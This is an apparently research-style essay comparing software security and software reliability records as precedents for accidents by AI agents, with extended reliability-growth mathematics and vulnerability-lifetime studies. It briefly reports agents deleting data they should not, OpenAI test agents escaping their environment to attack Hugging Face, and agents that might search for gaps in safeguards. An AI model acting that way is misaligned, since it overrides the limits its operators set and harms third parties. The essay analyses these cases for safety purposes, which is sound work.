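# Software security or software reliability: which record fits accidents by AI agents?

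## The argument from software insecurity and the objection to it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or changing files. Agents can do damage that nobody wanted. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, may delete the only copy of a database. This is a failure, which occurs when a system does something it should not or fails to do something it should. Failures usually trace back to a fault, or bug, which is a defect in a system that can lead to a failure. Damage done by a system is an accident when no attacker caused it. An attacker is a person or program that searches for faults in order to exploit them.

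Many people hope that small accidents of this sort will come before large ones, and that companies will repair their agents in time because the small ones will make them lose money and reputation. Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, takes aviation as the model. Decker notes that there is no grand theory of why airplanes crash. An engine fails from metal fatigue, inspections become mandatory, and that kind of crash stops. Engineers also test in advance and build in redundancy, so they don't have to wait for a crash to learn something. Richard Hanania (2026) likewise describes AI safety as a process, and compares most of the alarming recent incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags.

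Some go further and welcome small accidents. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares this to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug caused it to overwhelm some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, and the commentary considers an accident like this fortunate because it does little harm and is easy to understand. But the team started with four part-time workers, and an international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build.

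Some doubts about the hope do not depend on the history of software. In a 2023 piece on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined developers who react to early problems but still fall short, because safety is hard to measure and the pressure to race ahead is strong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Simon Willison, 2025) relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's worry that an organization that gets away with unsafe practices comes to regard them as normal. Organizations could then draw the wrong lesson from a string of mild accidents. The argument from software insecurity differs from these doubts because it rests on a track record.

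### The argument in premises

1. Breaches of computer systems are costly.
2. Software stayed insecure for decades all the same.
3. Companies sell AI agents under conditions similar to those under which they sold that software.
4. So costly accidents by AI agents need not lead companies to make agents safe.

The conclusion is only that cost by itself does not guarantee that agents will become safe, though they still might. Each premise has some support, but the amount varies.

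Breaches are clearly costly, but it matters who pays. In *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that the owner of the breached network bears the whole cost and the company that sold the vulnerable software bears none of it. If he is right, the people best placed to prevent breaches have paid little for them, even though society has paid a lot.

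Windows 95 is a good example of the decades of insecurity. Any program on early personal computers could do anything to any file. According to Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, Microsoft could not repair this and had to move its users to a different operating system, which took until the 2000s, and work on other holes took decades. In a smaller example, *Security Mindset* (2022) by elspood, a security veteran, describes reporting the same cross-site scripting hole to the same developers every year. Such a hole lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. The developers kept writing filters against the attack strings in the latest report, but the correct repair was to encode the site's output so that browsers would never treat a visitor's text as code.

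The software industry improved its defenses, but attackers improved too. A system that is better than it was ten years ago may be no safer against the people now attacking it, so "stayed insecure" describes how well defenders are doing relative to attackers.

The judgments of informed people make it plausible that AI is being developed under conditions similar to those that made software insecure, but they do not establish how close the similarity is. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, blamed software insecurity on an industry that put speed to market and features first. Reed (2023), who reports the remark, sees the same haste in generative AI. After the Hugging Face incident, the computer scientist Justin Cappos said in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that a company facing competition has little incentive to impose safety controls on itself alone.

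### The objection

One objection is that the argument leaves out attackers, who may entirely explain why software stayed insecure. Security is how well a system withstands attackers, and a vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to make the system fail in a way the attacker wants. On this view, software stayed insecure because people kept looking for more vulnerabilities after each repair, whereas nobody looks for the circumstances in which an agent will delete the wrong database. The decades of insecurity are therefore evidence about a different problem, and the right precedent for agent accidents is software's record of reliability, meaning how rarely a system fails under ordinary use.

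Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) gives the clearest version of the reasoning. If a defence blocks 99% of novel attacks, attackers study it and adapt, and it soon blocks almost none. But if a training technique gives an AI model good values 99% of the time, the rate stays at 99%, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training, does not look for ways round the technique.

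Pope is writing about training, and grants that once a model is in public use, some people will search for inputs that make it misbehave. The objection therefore has to extend Pope's point to agents at work. This is reasonable when the agent's users are honest and nobody has tampered with what it reads, because ordinary requests do not adapt to safeguards either. But a steady failure rate can still be too high. If agents did serious damage in one task out of 100,000, and people gave them ten million tasks a day, they would cause about a hundred accidents a day without any attacker being involved.

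A repair that is poor for security can be tolerable for reliability, as the developers in elspood's story illustrate. They kept adding to a list of forbidden strings, which was useless because an attacker could always try a string that was not on it. If all the users had been honest and had only occasionally pasted in something garbled, the same list would have caught more of the trouble every year.

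People in the security industry draw the contrast too, usually with airplanes. Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* opens with a remark by Dug Song, the founder of Duo Security, that a plane crashes the same way once or perhaps twice, while organizations suffer the same breach over and over. The newsletter explains that attackers often respond to a security control with a new line of attack, whereas gravity does not learn and a seatbelt does not provoke a new kind of crash.

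This is weaker support for the objection than it sounds, because the same newsletter lists other differences between planes and company networks. Crashes kill people, while most businesses can treat a breach as a routine expense. Cars and roads are standardized, while each company's network is messy in its own way. With so many differences, we cannot conclude that attackers are what made security so bad. Perhaps investigators examine crashes thoroughly because crashes are horrifying. Ordinary software failures are a fairer comparison with breaches, since they happen in the same products, from the same companies, to the same customers.

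### Noise and forgery

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example that isolates the effect of an attacker better than airplanes do. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. So that Bob can detect damage, she also sends a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the rule to the message he receives and compares the result with *S*. If noise has flipped some of the bits, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. A 32-bit checksum would miss only about one randomly scrambled message in four billion.

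A forger, Eve, who intercepts the message can replace *m* with her own, compute its checksum by the same public rule, and send both to Bob, whose check will always pass. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot compute the code for her forged message.

The same equipment that misses only one in four billion messages damaged by noise misses every message that Eve damages. So even a long history of successful forgeries wouldn't show Bob how well checksums catch damage from noise, and a spotless history with noise wouldn't show that they protect him from Eve.

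Lin and colleagues use the example to distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and security as withstanding intentional attacks. Safety in this sense is close to reliability but not identical, because a system can fail often without doing harm, or fail once and do severe harm.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security by what each protects and by the kind of threat each addresses. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. On threats, their view resembles that of Lin and colleagues, with safety concerned mostly with accidents and security mostly with adversaries. The two distinctions can classify the same incident differently. If an attacker tricks an agent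 into wiping a company's records, the harm to the company is a safety matter and the cause is a security matter. The dispute about software concerns the cause, since the question is whether anyone was hunting for the fault.

The difference in threat leads to a difference in arithmetic. Accidental failures, Qi and colleagues argue, come from a fairly stable source, so past frequencies are a decent guide to future ones, rare surprises aside. An engineer can try to make the average loss small:

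minimize over θ: E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from ordinary use.

Here θ stands for the design of the system, x for the situation it meets, and L for the resulting loss. Against an adversary the average is beside the point, because the adversary chooses the situation. The engineer must make the worst case tolerable:

minimize over θ: max L(θ, x), over every x the attacker can bring about.

An attacker may be able to cause a failure every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million times. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to security, and a single successful attack can discredit a defence that had looked excellent on average.

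A safeguard can therefore fail to stop attackers and still be worth having. Qi and colleagues say that training language models to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though determined users can easily get round it. They cite a similar result from image recognition, where a defence that attackers had already beaten still made a model noticeably more robust to ordinary image corruption. This is some of the better evidence for the objection, because it shows that a single system can become more reliable without becoming secure.

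Safety and security are not completely separate. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an attacker breaks a protected part of a system, the system then behaves abnormally, and people outside it get hurt. In such cases, safety requires security. They also admit that it is not always obvious who counts as an attacker, as when people provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay out of curiosity or for fun. Lin and colleagues add that a safety flaw can also weaken security. A model that is too trusting, for example, is easier for an attacker to manipulate.

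### When a record carries over

A forecast about a new case can change completely with the choice of reference class, the set of past cases on which the forecast is based. Decker puts AI in a class with aircraft. Scott Alexander objects, in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, that AI belongs somewhere between airplanes and people. A captive who obeys his captors while they can punish him may stop once he is stronger than they are, and captors who had simply corrected each act of disobedience would not have foreseen this. Airplanes do not pose this problem. AI agents resemble both airplanes and people in some respects, so asking which they resemble more cannot settle whether they pose it.

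A better test is whether the process that produced a record is also present in the new case, since the record applies only to the extent that it is. The history of forgery does not apply to noise on a line because no forger is involved.

Applied to software insecurity, the test only partly supports the objection, because attackers were not the only cause of that record. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak traces insecurity to weak incentives and the tedium of upkeep: many hospitals and city halls cannot afford staff to install every update. Both causes remain when there is no attacker. A company that neglects security faults because the harm falls on other people may also neglect the faults that lead to accidents. Barak also thinks that the misbehaviour of current models is not adversarial, but that it may well become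 extremely harmful as people give AI systems more important work.

The reliability record has to pass the same test. Where software became reliable, it did so because use exposed faults, people noticed them, and the repairs held. This may not happen with agents. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier observes that a developer can forbid each misdeed once it has happened, but that goals in human language are always underspecified, so there will be other misdeeds to forbid. And if an agent is capable enough to search for unforeseen ways of reaching its goal, a possibility that *AI safety mindset* takes seriously, then the agent itself may look for gaps in the safeguards after all.

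Still, the reliability record can help show how much of software's insecurity was due to attackers, which the security record cannot. It covers the same companies under much the same commercial pressures, but without attackers. If ordinary software has been as persistently unreliable as it has been insecure, then attackers were not the main problem, and the argument from insecurity still stands without them. If software became dependable under those pressures, the objection is largely right about the past, and the remaining question is whether agents fail and get repaired the way software does.

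## How ordinary use removes software faults

Software often becomes more reliable because people use it. Some users run into a fault while using a program for their own purposes. One of them tells the vendor, who repairs the fault and sends out a corrected version. Engineers use the term reliability growth for the fall in the failure rate as use and testing reveal faults and programmers remove them. A common measure of reliability is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next.

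Even when nobody is looking for faults, users determine which ones come to light, because they choose which functions to run and what data to enter. *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), on the blog Shape of Code, counts users among the causes of faults for this reason. A mistake in the code that saves a document will probably show up on the day of release, while one that matters only when someone prints 400 pages on 29 February may stay hidden for years.

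Frequent faults therefore tend to show up first. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* gives a rough illustration. After ten minutes of testing, a tester might find a fault that causes a failure every ten minutes on average. After half an hour, with some luck, the tester finds one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. After a million hours, testers should have found nearly every fault that causes failures more often than once in a million hours. If so, reliability grows in proportion to testing time. This is about right for large systems, but the growth is slower than one would expect from looking at any single fault.

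### One fault and many faults

Suppose that fault *i* causes *E*ᵢ failures per hour on average, and that the vendor repairs it the first time it causes one. The probability that the fault is still in the program after *t* hours of use is

*p*ᵢ(*t*) = exp(−*E*ᵢ*t*),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *e* is about 2.718. The rate *E*ᵢ depends on how many of the situations that the program meets will trigger the fault. A fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 hours.

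To get the failure rate of the whole program, multiply each fault's rate by the chance that the fault is still there, and add up the results for all the faults that were in the program at the start:

*E*(*t*) = Σ *E*ᵢ exp(−*E*ᵢ*t*).

Every term in this sum shrinks exponentially, so one might expect the sum to do the same. But when engineers measured large systems, they found a much slower decline, close to

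*E*(*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*.

*K* is a constant that depends on how many faults the program had at the start and how their failure rates were distributed. Under this law, doubling the amount of use halves the number of failures per hour. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain why the whole program improves so much more slowly than its parts.

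This is because different faults cause most of the failures at different times. For example, a program might have six faults, where the most frequent one causes a failure every 10 hours and each of the others causes failures a tenth as often as the one before. The table gives the expected number of failures from each fault per million hours of use.

| Average time between failures from this fault | New program | After 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
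|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 hours | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 368 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 100 | 90 | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All six faults | 111,111 | 470 | 47 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, failures from the once-in-1,000-hours fault fall by a factor of about 8,000. The total falls only by a factor of ten, because most of the remaining failures come from a rarer fault that the first 1,000 hours did little to remove. Getting rid of it takes ten times as many hours again.

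By the same reasoning, Brady and colleagues show that a part of a program that people seldom run adds about as much to the overall failure rate as a busy part does. Users who rarely run a piece of code also rarely expose its faults, so more faults remain in it.

The table is so neat because its faults are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. Real faults seem to be spread roughly this way. In the experiment described in *Software reliability*, researchers repeatedly ran software on independently generated inputs and found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely. As they corrected errors, the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line, so each correction cut the rate by about the same proportion. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) takes this pattern as its main assumption, citing engineers'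 experience that a program has many faults with low failure rates and few with high ones.

Still, *K*/*t* is an approximation. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) cites an analysis by Mullen in which a log-normal distribution of failure rates fitted data from IBM better. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, so faults with extremely low failure rates are scarce. A program with this distribution would eventually improve faster than *K*/*t*.

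### A guaranteed minimum

It is possible to put a floor under reliability without knowing how the failure rates are spread. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, proved that a program which starts with *N* faults has, after *T* hours of use, an average failure rate of at most *N*/(*eT*). In terms of the time between failures,

MTBF ≥ *eT*/*N*.

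Here *T* counts the hours on all copies of the program together, provided that every copy gets the repairs.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives a short proof that, after *T* hours of use, *N* faults can add no more than *N*/(*eT*) to the failure rate. A very frequent fault adds almost nothing because it has almost certainly been removed by then, and a very rare one adds almost nothing because it hardly ever causes a failure. The most any one fault can add is 1/(*eT*), which happens when it causes failures at a rate of exactly 1/*T*.

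If a program started with 1,000 faults and has run for a million hours, say on 1,000 computers for six weeks without a break, the bound guarantees an MTBF of 2.718 × 1,000,000 / 1,000, or about 2,700 hours. That is nearly four months of continuous running on one computer. In the worst case, each fault causes a failure once in a million hours on average. About 368 faults would then remain after the million hours, and together they would cause a failure about every 2,700 hours.

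A vendor who can estimate *N* on the day of release can therefore estimate the program's minimum reliability years later. But *N* may be very large. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, puts commercial software at around 30 faults per thousand lines of code. At that rate, Windows XP, with 35 million lines, would have had more than a million. For a program with a million faults, a million hours of use guarantees an MTBF of only 2.7 hours, and it would take a billion hours to guarantee 2,700. A popular product can reach a billion hours in less than a year if a million people use it for three hours a day.

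The guarantee is also pessimistic by design. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate in their 2003 paper that the guaranteed MTBF is two or three times higher if the failure rates follow a log-normal distribution with the spread typical of complex software.

The original bound needs three assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change how often the remaining faults cause failures.
- People go on using the program in the same way, so that each fault keeps its failure rate.
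- Someone detects and corrects a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

No real product meets all of these conditions, but small departures do limited harm. If some repairs introduce new faults, or if use fluctuates, the failure rate rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern, and Bishop reports that the bound should still hold over longer periods. A large change in how people use the program is more serious. In field data from a commercial telephone switch, reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, and Bishop suggests that this may have been when the switch went from field trials into full service.

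Bishop gives a small example of how much such a change can raise the maximum failure rate. A program has an opening block of code followed by two branches of the same length. Testers send 99% of their runs down one branch, but customers use both equally. The maximum failure rate is 17 times higher than testers would have estimated from their runs, because the rarely tested branch still has most of its faults. If the testers had divided their runs equally, the maximum would not have risen even if customers had heavily favored one branch.

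### IBM's rare faults

The best-known data on this come from Edward Adams, who analysed the design errors that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Littlewood gives a higher figure, with more than 60% of the faults being this rare. On either figure, a customer could use the software for an entire career without encountering most of these rare faults.

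IBM heard about these rare faults only because it had so many customers. If a fault causes trouble once in 5,000 years of running and 5,000 machines are in use, one of them will hit it about once a year. Littlewood adds that Adams could count only the faults that somebody reported, so rare faults may have been even more common than the data suggest. The systems had many thousands of these faults and were still reliable enough for their users.

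Adams asked whether customers should install repairs before they had trouble. Most of the benefit came from repairing a fairly small number of frequent faults that customers found early in a product's life. After that, a typical customer did better to wait for a problem, since a repair could introduce a new fault and the old one would probably never have caused trouble.

According to Anderson, Adams found that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time that customers reported them. If each fault had to cause eight failures, instead of one, before the vendor removed it, the guaranteed MTBF would be about twelve times lower. In the example with 1,000 faults and a million hours, it would be about 220 hours instead of 2,700. It would still double whenever total use doubled. Slow repair therefore makes software less reliable at any given time but does not stop it from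 improving, as long as the vendor eventually fixes the faults.

### Why it is enough to remove the faults that bite

The computer scientist Hoare wrote *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) after spending years on methods for proving programs correct. In the 1970s, it had seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of software. But by 1996, programs with tens of millions of lines were running telephone exchanges, and hardly anyone had proved anything about them.

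Part of Hoare's explanation concerns debugging, which he compares to controlling mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. This is hopeless against real mosquitoes, which can only be controlled by draining the swamp, but it works quite well for software. Hoare suggests this is because software has two populations of faults. A few cause failures right away, while a much larger number hardly ever do. Programmers can fix the first kind and live comfortably with the rest.

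Ordinary use removes faults because people use programs in very repetitive ways. Users take only a tiny proportion of the enormous number of possible paths through a program's code, even when the program is as general-purpose as possible. The first tests and customers cover most of the paths that anyone will ever take. Once programmers have corrected the errors on those paths, users seldom take a new path, and the rate of new error reports falls to a low and almost constant level.

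At that stage, Hoare writes, a typical newly discovered error would not be expected to happen again for 5,000 years. If customers find a hundred such errors in a year, the code must contain about half a million. Even if programmers corrected every error that turned up and never made a new one, they would need a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20%. Hoare concludes that both the customer and the supplier would be better off leaving such errors alone.

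Hoare presents the two populations as a conjecture and asks whether anyone can observe them in practice. The evidence on failure rates suggests a continuous spread, with no clear gap between vicious and gentle faults. Hoare's explanation still largely holds, because swatting works whenever a small share of the faults causes most of the failures. A continuous spread can also produce the almost constant rate of reports that Hoare describes. Under the *K*/*t* law, the failure rate of a product after ten years of steady use will fall by only about 9% in the eleventh year, which customers would hardly notice.

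Brady and colleagues prove that debugging removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the program passing its tests, which they call a version of Murphy's law. The other faults stay in the code, and some may cause failures if people start using the program differently. They also matter to anyone who searches for faults on purpose and has no reason to use the program in the usual ways.

Software also became reliable by tolerating faults as well as by removing them. Hoare describes checking programs that regularly scan a system's records and reset any suspicious ones to safe values. In one kind of embedded system, these checks lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months, though the underlying faults remained. This suited telephone exchanges, where nobody noticed the occasional loss of data, but Hoare would not recommend it for air traffic control.

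### Four conditions

Reliability growth depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because ordinary software so often meets them.

Both the software and the way people use it have to stay stable for long enough. Hours of use are evidence only about the code people were running and what they were doing with it. Hoare observes that vendors often deliver a new version before the old one has stabilized, and the error rate rises sharply again. Even unchanged software can seem to get worse when someone new starts using it. Brady and colleagues describe programs that one team had tested until it found very few faults, but the next tester quickly found several important ones by trying different things.

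Failures also have to be visible. A user will notice a crash, but perhaps nobody will notice a slightly wrong figure in a report. The exponential term for a fault shrinks only because someone notices the failure and acts on it, so a fault whose failures go unnoticed keeps causing them at its full rate *E*ᵢ however long people use the program.

Then somebody has to report the failure to a person who can repair the fault. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a guide for people who buy and build military equipment, warns that users report too few failures and often misdiagnose them, especially when the failure is brief or someone gets the system working again on the spot. Hoare says programmers may find it quicker to work around an error in someone else's code than to report it. Even reported faults are not always repaired. Anderson's research team once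 gave a vendor nine months to repair a security flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

Finally, repairs have to last, though they need not be perfect. Some modellers assume that programmers succeed in removing a fault only 85% of the time, and Brady and colleagues find that this leads to a similar analysis. But if old faults keep returning, use will not reduce their number. Hoare says this was a real danger in large systems, because the code around a fault was often obscure and the next change to it could easily bring the same fault back. Programmers dealt with this by keeping every test that had ever exposed a fault and rerunning them all, overnight or at the weekend, after each round of changes. If the new version failed, they kept using the old one. Such tests are useful because a conventional program usually does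 the same thing given the same input in the same state, so a program that passes an old test today will usually handle that case correctly tomorrow.

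## How attackers find the faults that use leaves behind

A program that has become reliable through use still contains many faults that almost never cause a failure. An attacker may need only one of them to break in, and the defender has to find and remove that same fault first. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson worked out how large an advantage this gives the attacker.

### Any fault or one particular fault

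Anderson supposes that Windows 2000 has a million faults, each with a mean time between failures of a billion hours. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test the software for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year.

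A million faults that each cause a failure once in a billion hours will together cause one every 1,000 hours. In Anderson's example, the attacker, Paddy, tests for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one fault. The defender, Brian, finds 100,000 in the same year, but there is only a 10% chance that Paddy's fault is among them.

Both of Brian's figures are ten times too high for the stated assumptions. Ten million hours of testing, with a failure every 1,000 hours, will expose about 10,000 faults. The chance that Brian has found one particular fault is

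1 − exp(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1%.

The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion. Anderson expected Brian to find Paddy's fault after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian would find less than 10% of all the faults in ten years, and probably no more than one of Paddy's ten. Brian would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding any particular fault.

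Paddy's advantage as the attacker comes from the number of faults. If there are *N* faults and each causes a failure about *E* times per hour, he needs about 1/(*NE*) hours to find one. Brian, the defender, needs about 1/*E* hours to have a good chance of finding that same fault, which is *N* times as long. With a million faults, Brian would need a million times as many hours as Paddy, but he has only 10,000 times as many.

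Anderson considered several ways defenders might overcome this disadvantage. Perhaps only 1% of the faults are useful to an attacker. Paddy would then need 100,000 hours to find one, but he could recruit 100 volunteers or trade discoveries with other attackers. Brian would still have only a 1% chance a year of finding the same fault. A single repair might also remove many faults at once. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, in which data spills out of the memory reserved for it, a new compiler might prevent them all. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that they can find nearly all its faults. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it would make their products less attractive to developers of other software.

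### The same faults under ordinary use

Anderson's example leaves out the people who use Windows for their own purposes. He estimates that reporting a Windows flaw to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans. If 250 million people each used Windows for 1,000 hours a year, every fault would cause about 250 failures a year.

| | Hours a year | Different faults found in a year | Chance of finding one particular fault |
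|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Brian | 10 million | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Ordinary users | 250 billion | all of them | practically 100% |

On average, a user would run into any given fault after a day and a half. If users reported every failure and the vendor repaired each fault immediately, almost none of the million faults would remain after three weeks. Even if the vendor waited for eight reports before repairing a fault, as IBM did, it would usually receive them within two weeks. Paddy, who needs a year to find one fault, would have almost none left to find.

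No vendor could repair a million faults in three weeks. But even a much slower version of this process would have made popular software very hard to attack, if an hour of ordinary use were as likely to reveal a fault as an hour of Brian's time.

They may not count because a fault does not have a single failure rate. It causes failures at one rate, *u*, when people use the program normally, and at another rate, *s*, when someone is searching for vulnerabilities. After *t* hours of use and *h* hours of search, the probability that nobody has come across it is

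exp(−*ut* − *sh*).

If *u* is zero, the number of users makes no difference.

A fault in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, shows how *u* can be practically zero. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code for this, which dates from 1998, would crash the machine if a single report both closed the only gap on the list and revealed a new one further on. For this to happen, the reported stretch had to begin at or before the start of the gap and also after the last byte the receiver had previously reported, and no number can satisfy both conditions.

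But OpenBSD compared positions in the data by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the wrong answer if they are more than about two billion apart, as they never are in genuine traffic. The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the beginning, so an attacker could send one about two billion away from the real data. OpenBSD would then evaluate both conditions as true and crash.

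The fault lasted for 27 years. Honest computers never send such a report, so more years of ordinary traffic would not have exposed it.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar fault in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices. It uses the number 65,535 to mark a position that belongs to no slice, so it can't distinguish such a position from one that belongs to a slice with that number. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so they don't trigger the fault. The fault had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, although Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a serious attack.

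Ordinary use removes some vulnerabilities, because some faults that annoy users would also be useful to attackers. But the vulnerabilities that remain in a popular program tend to be ones its users never trigger.

Defenders who search on purpose can find these faults too, if they look in the right places. In his paper on open and closed systems, Anderson warns that volunteers mostly want to fix the failures that irritate them, and that few will examine the Linux code for smart-card readers as closely as a hostile government might. He adds that concentrating on one part of a system helps attackers only if they are better than defenders at choosing which part. If both sides chose at random, no part would be more rewarding than any other.

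### Does the supply run out?

If people keep searching for vulnerabilities and vendors keep repairing them, fewer should remain. Several research groups have looked for this decline in the records of real products.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) examines 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities that became known between May 1998 and November 2005, and uses old versions of the source code to trace when each entered the system. Of these, 87 (62%) were already there at the start of that period. This is about what one would expect, since 61% of the code had not changed since then.

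Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability-growth models on the data, and one fitted acceptably. According to this model, people had found about two-thirds of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the period, and the time between reports had grown from 20 days to 42. The model's discovery rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, as it does for ordinary faults under the *K*/*t* law. So the security of unchanged code can improve in much the same way as its reliability, though in OpenBSD people took more than two and a half years to find half of the old vulnerabilities they eventually reported.

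Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching. If researchers had lost interest in the old code, reports would have fallen even if many vulnerabilities remained. An earlier study by Eric Rescorla had found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems it covered, including Windows NT 4.0. Ozment and Schechter partly blamed a database that did not reliably show when vulnerabilities had entered the code. But they had also picked OpenBSD because its developers cared so much about security, reasoning that if even OpenBSD had not improved, other systems presumably would not have either. Its improvement is weaker evidence about software whose developers cared less.

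In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of the Firefox browser. In both products, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from one release to the next, but in newly written code it rose and fell without a clear trend. The products seem to have improved because people kept repairing old code, even though programmers kept adding new vulnerabilities.

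Some of this improvement may not be real, because researchers can count a vulnerability only after someone has found it. A tenth of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted for more than seven years. Recent releases will therefore look safer than old ones even if they are not, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The count does not include the fault that Carlini and colleagues found in OpenBSD, which was in the code for nearly the whole 22 years.

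Another approach is to measure how long vulnerabilities last, which should depend less on how many people are searching. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) did this for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average lifetime was about four years, and project averages ranged from two years in the Chromium browser to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. These estimates depend heavily on how researchers date the origin of a vulnerability. For Firefox, Alexopoulos and colleagues give a median of 1,082 days, while Shi and colleagues give only 308. Shi and colleagues counted from the latest change to any of the lines that the repair altered, which makes vulnerabilities look younger than they are. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,171 vulnerabilities of known origin, so their figure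 is probably more accurate.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of a vulnerability at repair was rising by about 43 days a year. The remaining vulnerabilities would grow older if programmers were adding fewer than they removed, but the researchers think it more likely that programmers were adding at least as many as they removed. If they had been adding fewer, young vulnerabilities should have made up a shrinking share of the repairs, and the distribution of ages should have changed shape. Instead, the distribution kept its exponential shape and stretched toward older ages.

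In Chromium and some other projects, the average age of the code rose faster than the average age of its vulnerabilities. The oldest code may therefore be running out of vulnerabilities. Perhaps nobody was searching that code, although Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt it.

The exponential shape also lends some support to Anderson's example, in which all faults have the same MTBF. We would expect this shape if every vulnerability in a project had the same small chance of discovery each day. However, the data include only vulnerabilities that someone found, and there may be many others that are much harder to find.

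The history of fuzzers suggests that a new search method can raise *s* for faults that earlier methods had almost no chance of reaching, so people find more vulnerabilities in code that seemed to have none left. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to turn up a burst of old vulnerabilities in Linux, after which programmers would catch new ones sooner. But the lifetimes of memory faults, which fuzzers are well suited to find, followed the same trend as those of other vulnerabilities. In the Linux code for USB devices, a fuzzing project reported one batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. Another team then built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found still more.

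The fuzzers were still useful. One of them led to more than 3,000 repairs in Linux, but most of these faults never received an official vulnerability number, so they do not appear in the data.

A typical vulnerability spent years in the code before the public heard of it, then weeks or months more before it was repaired. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, found a median of 34 days between the first public mention of a vulnerability and its repair in a given project. Their sample leaves out repairs that took more than a year, so the true median is somewhat higher.

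### The honeymoon effect

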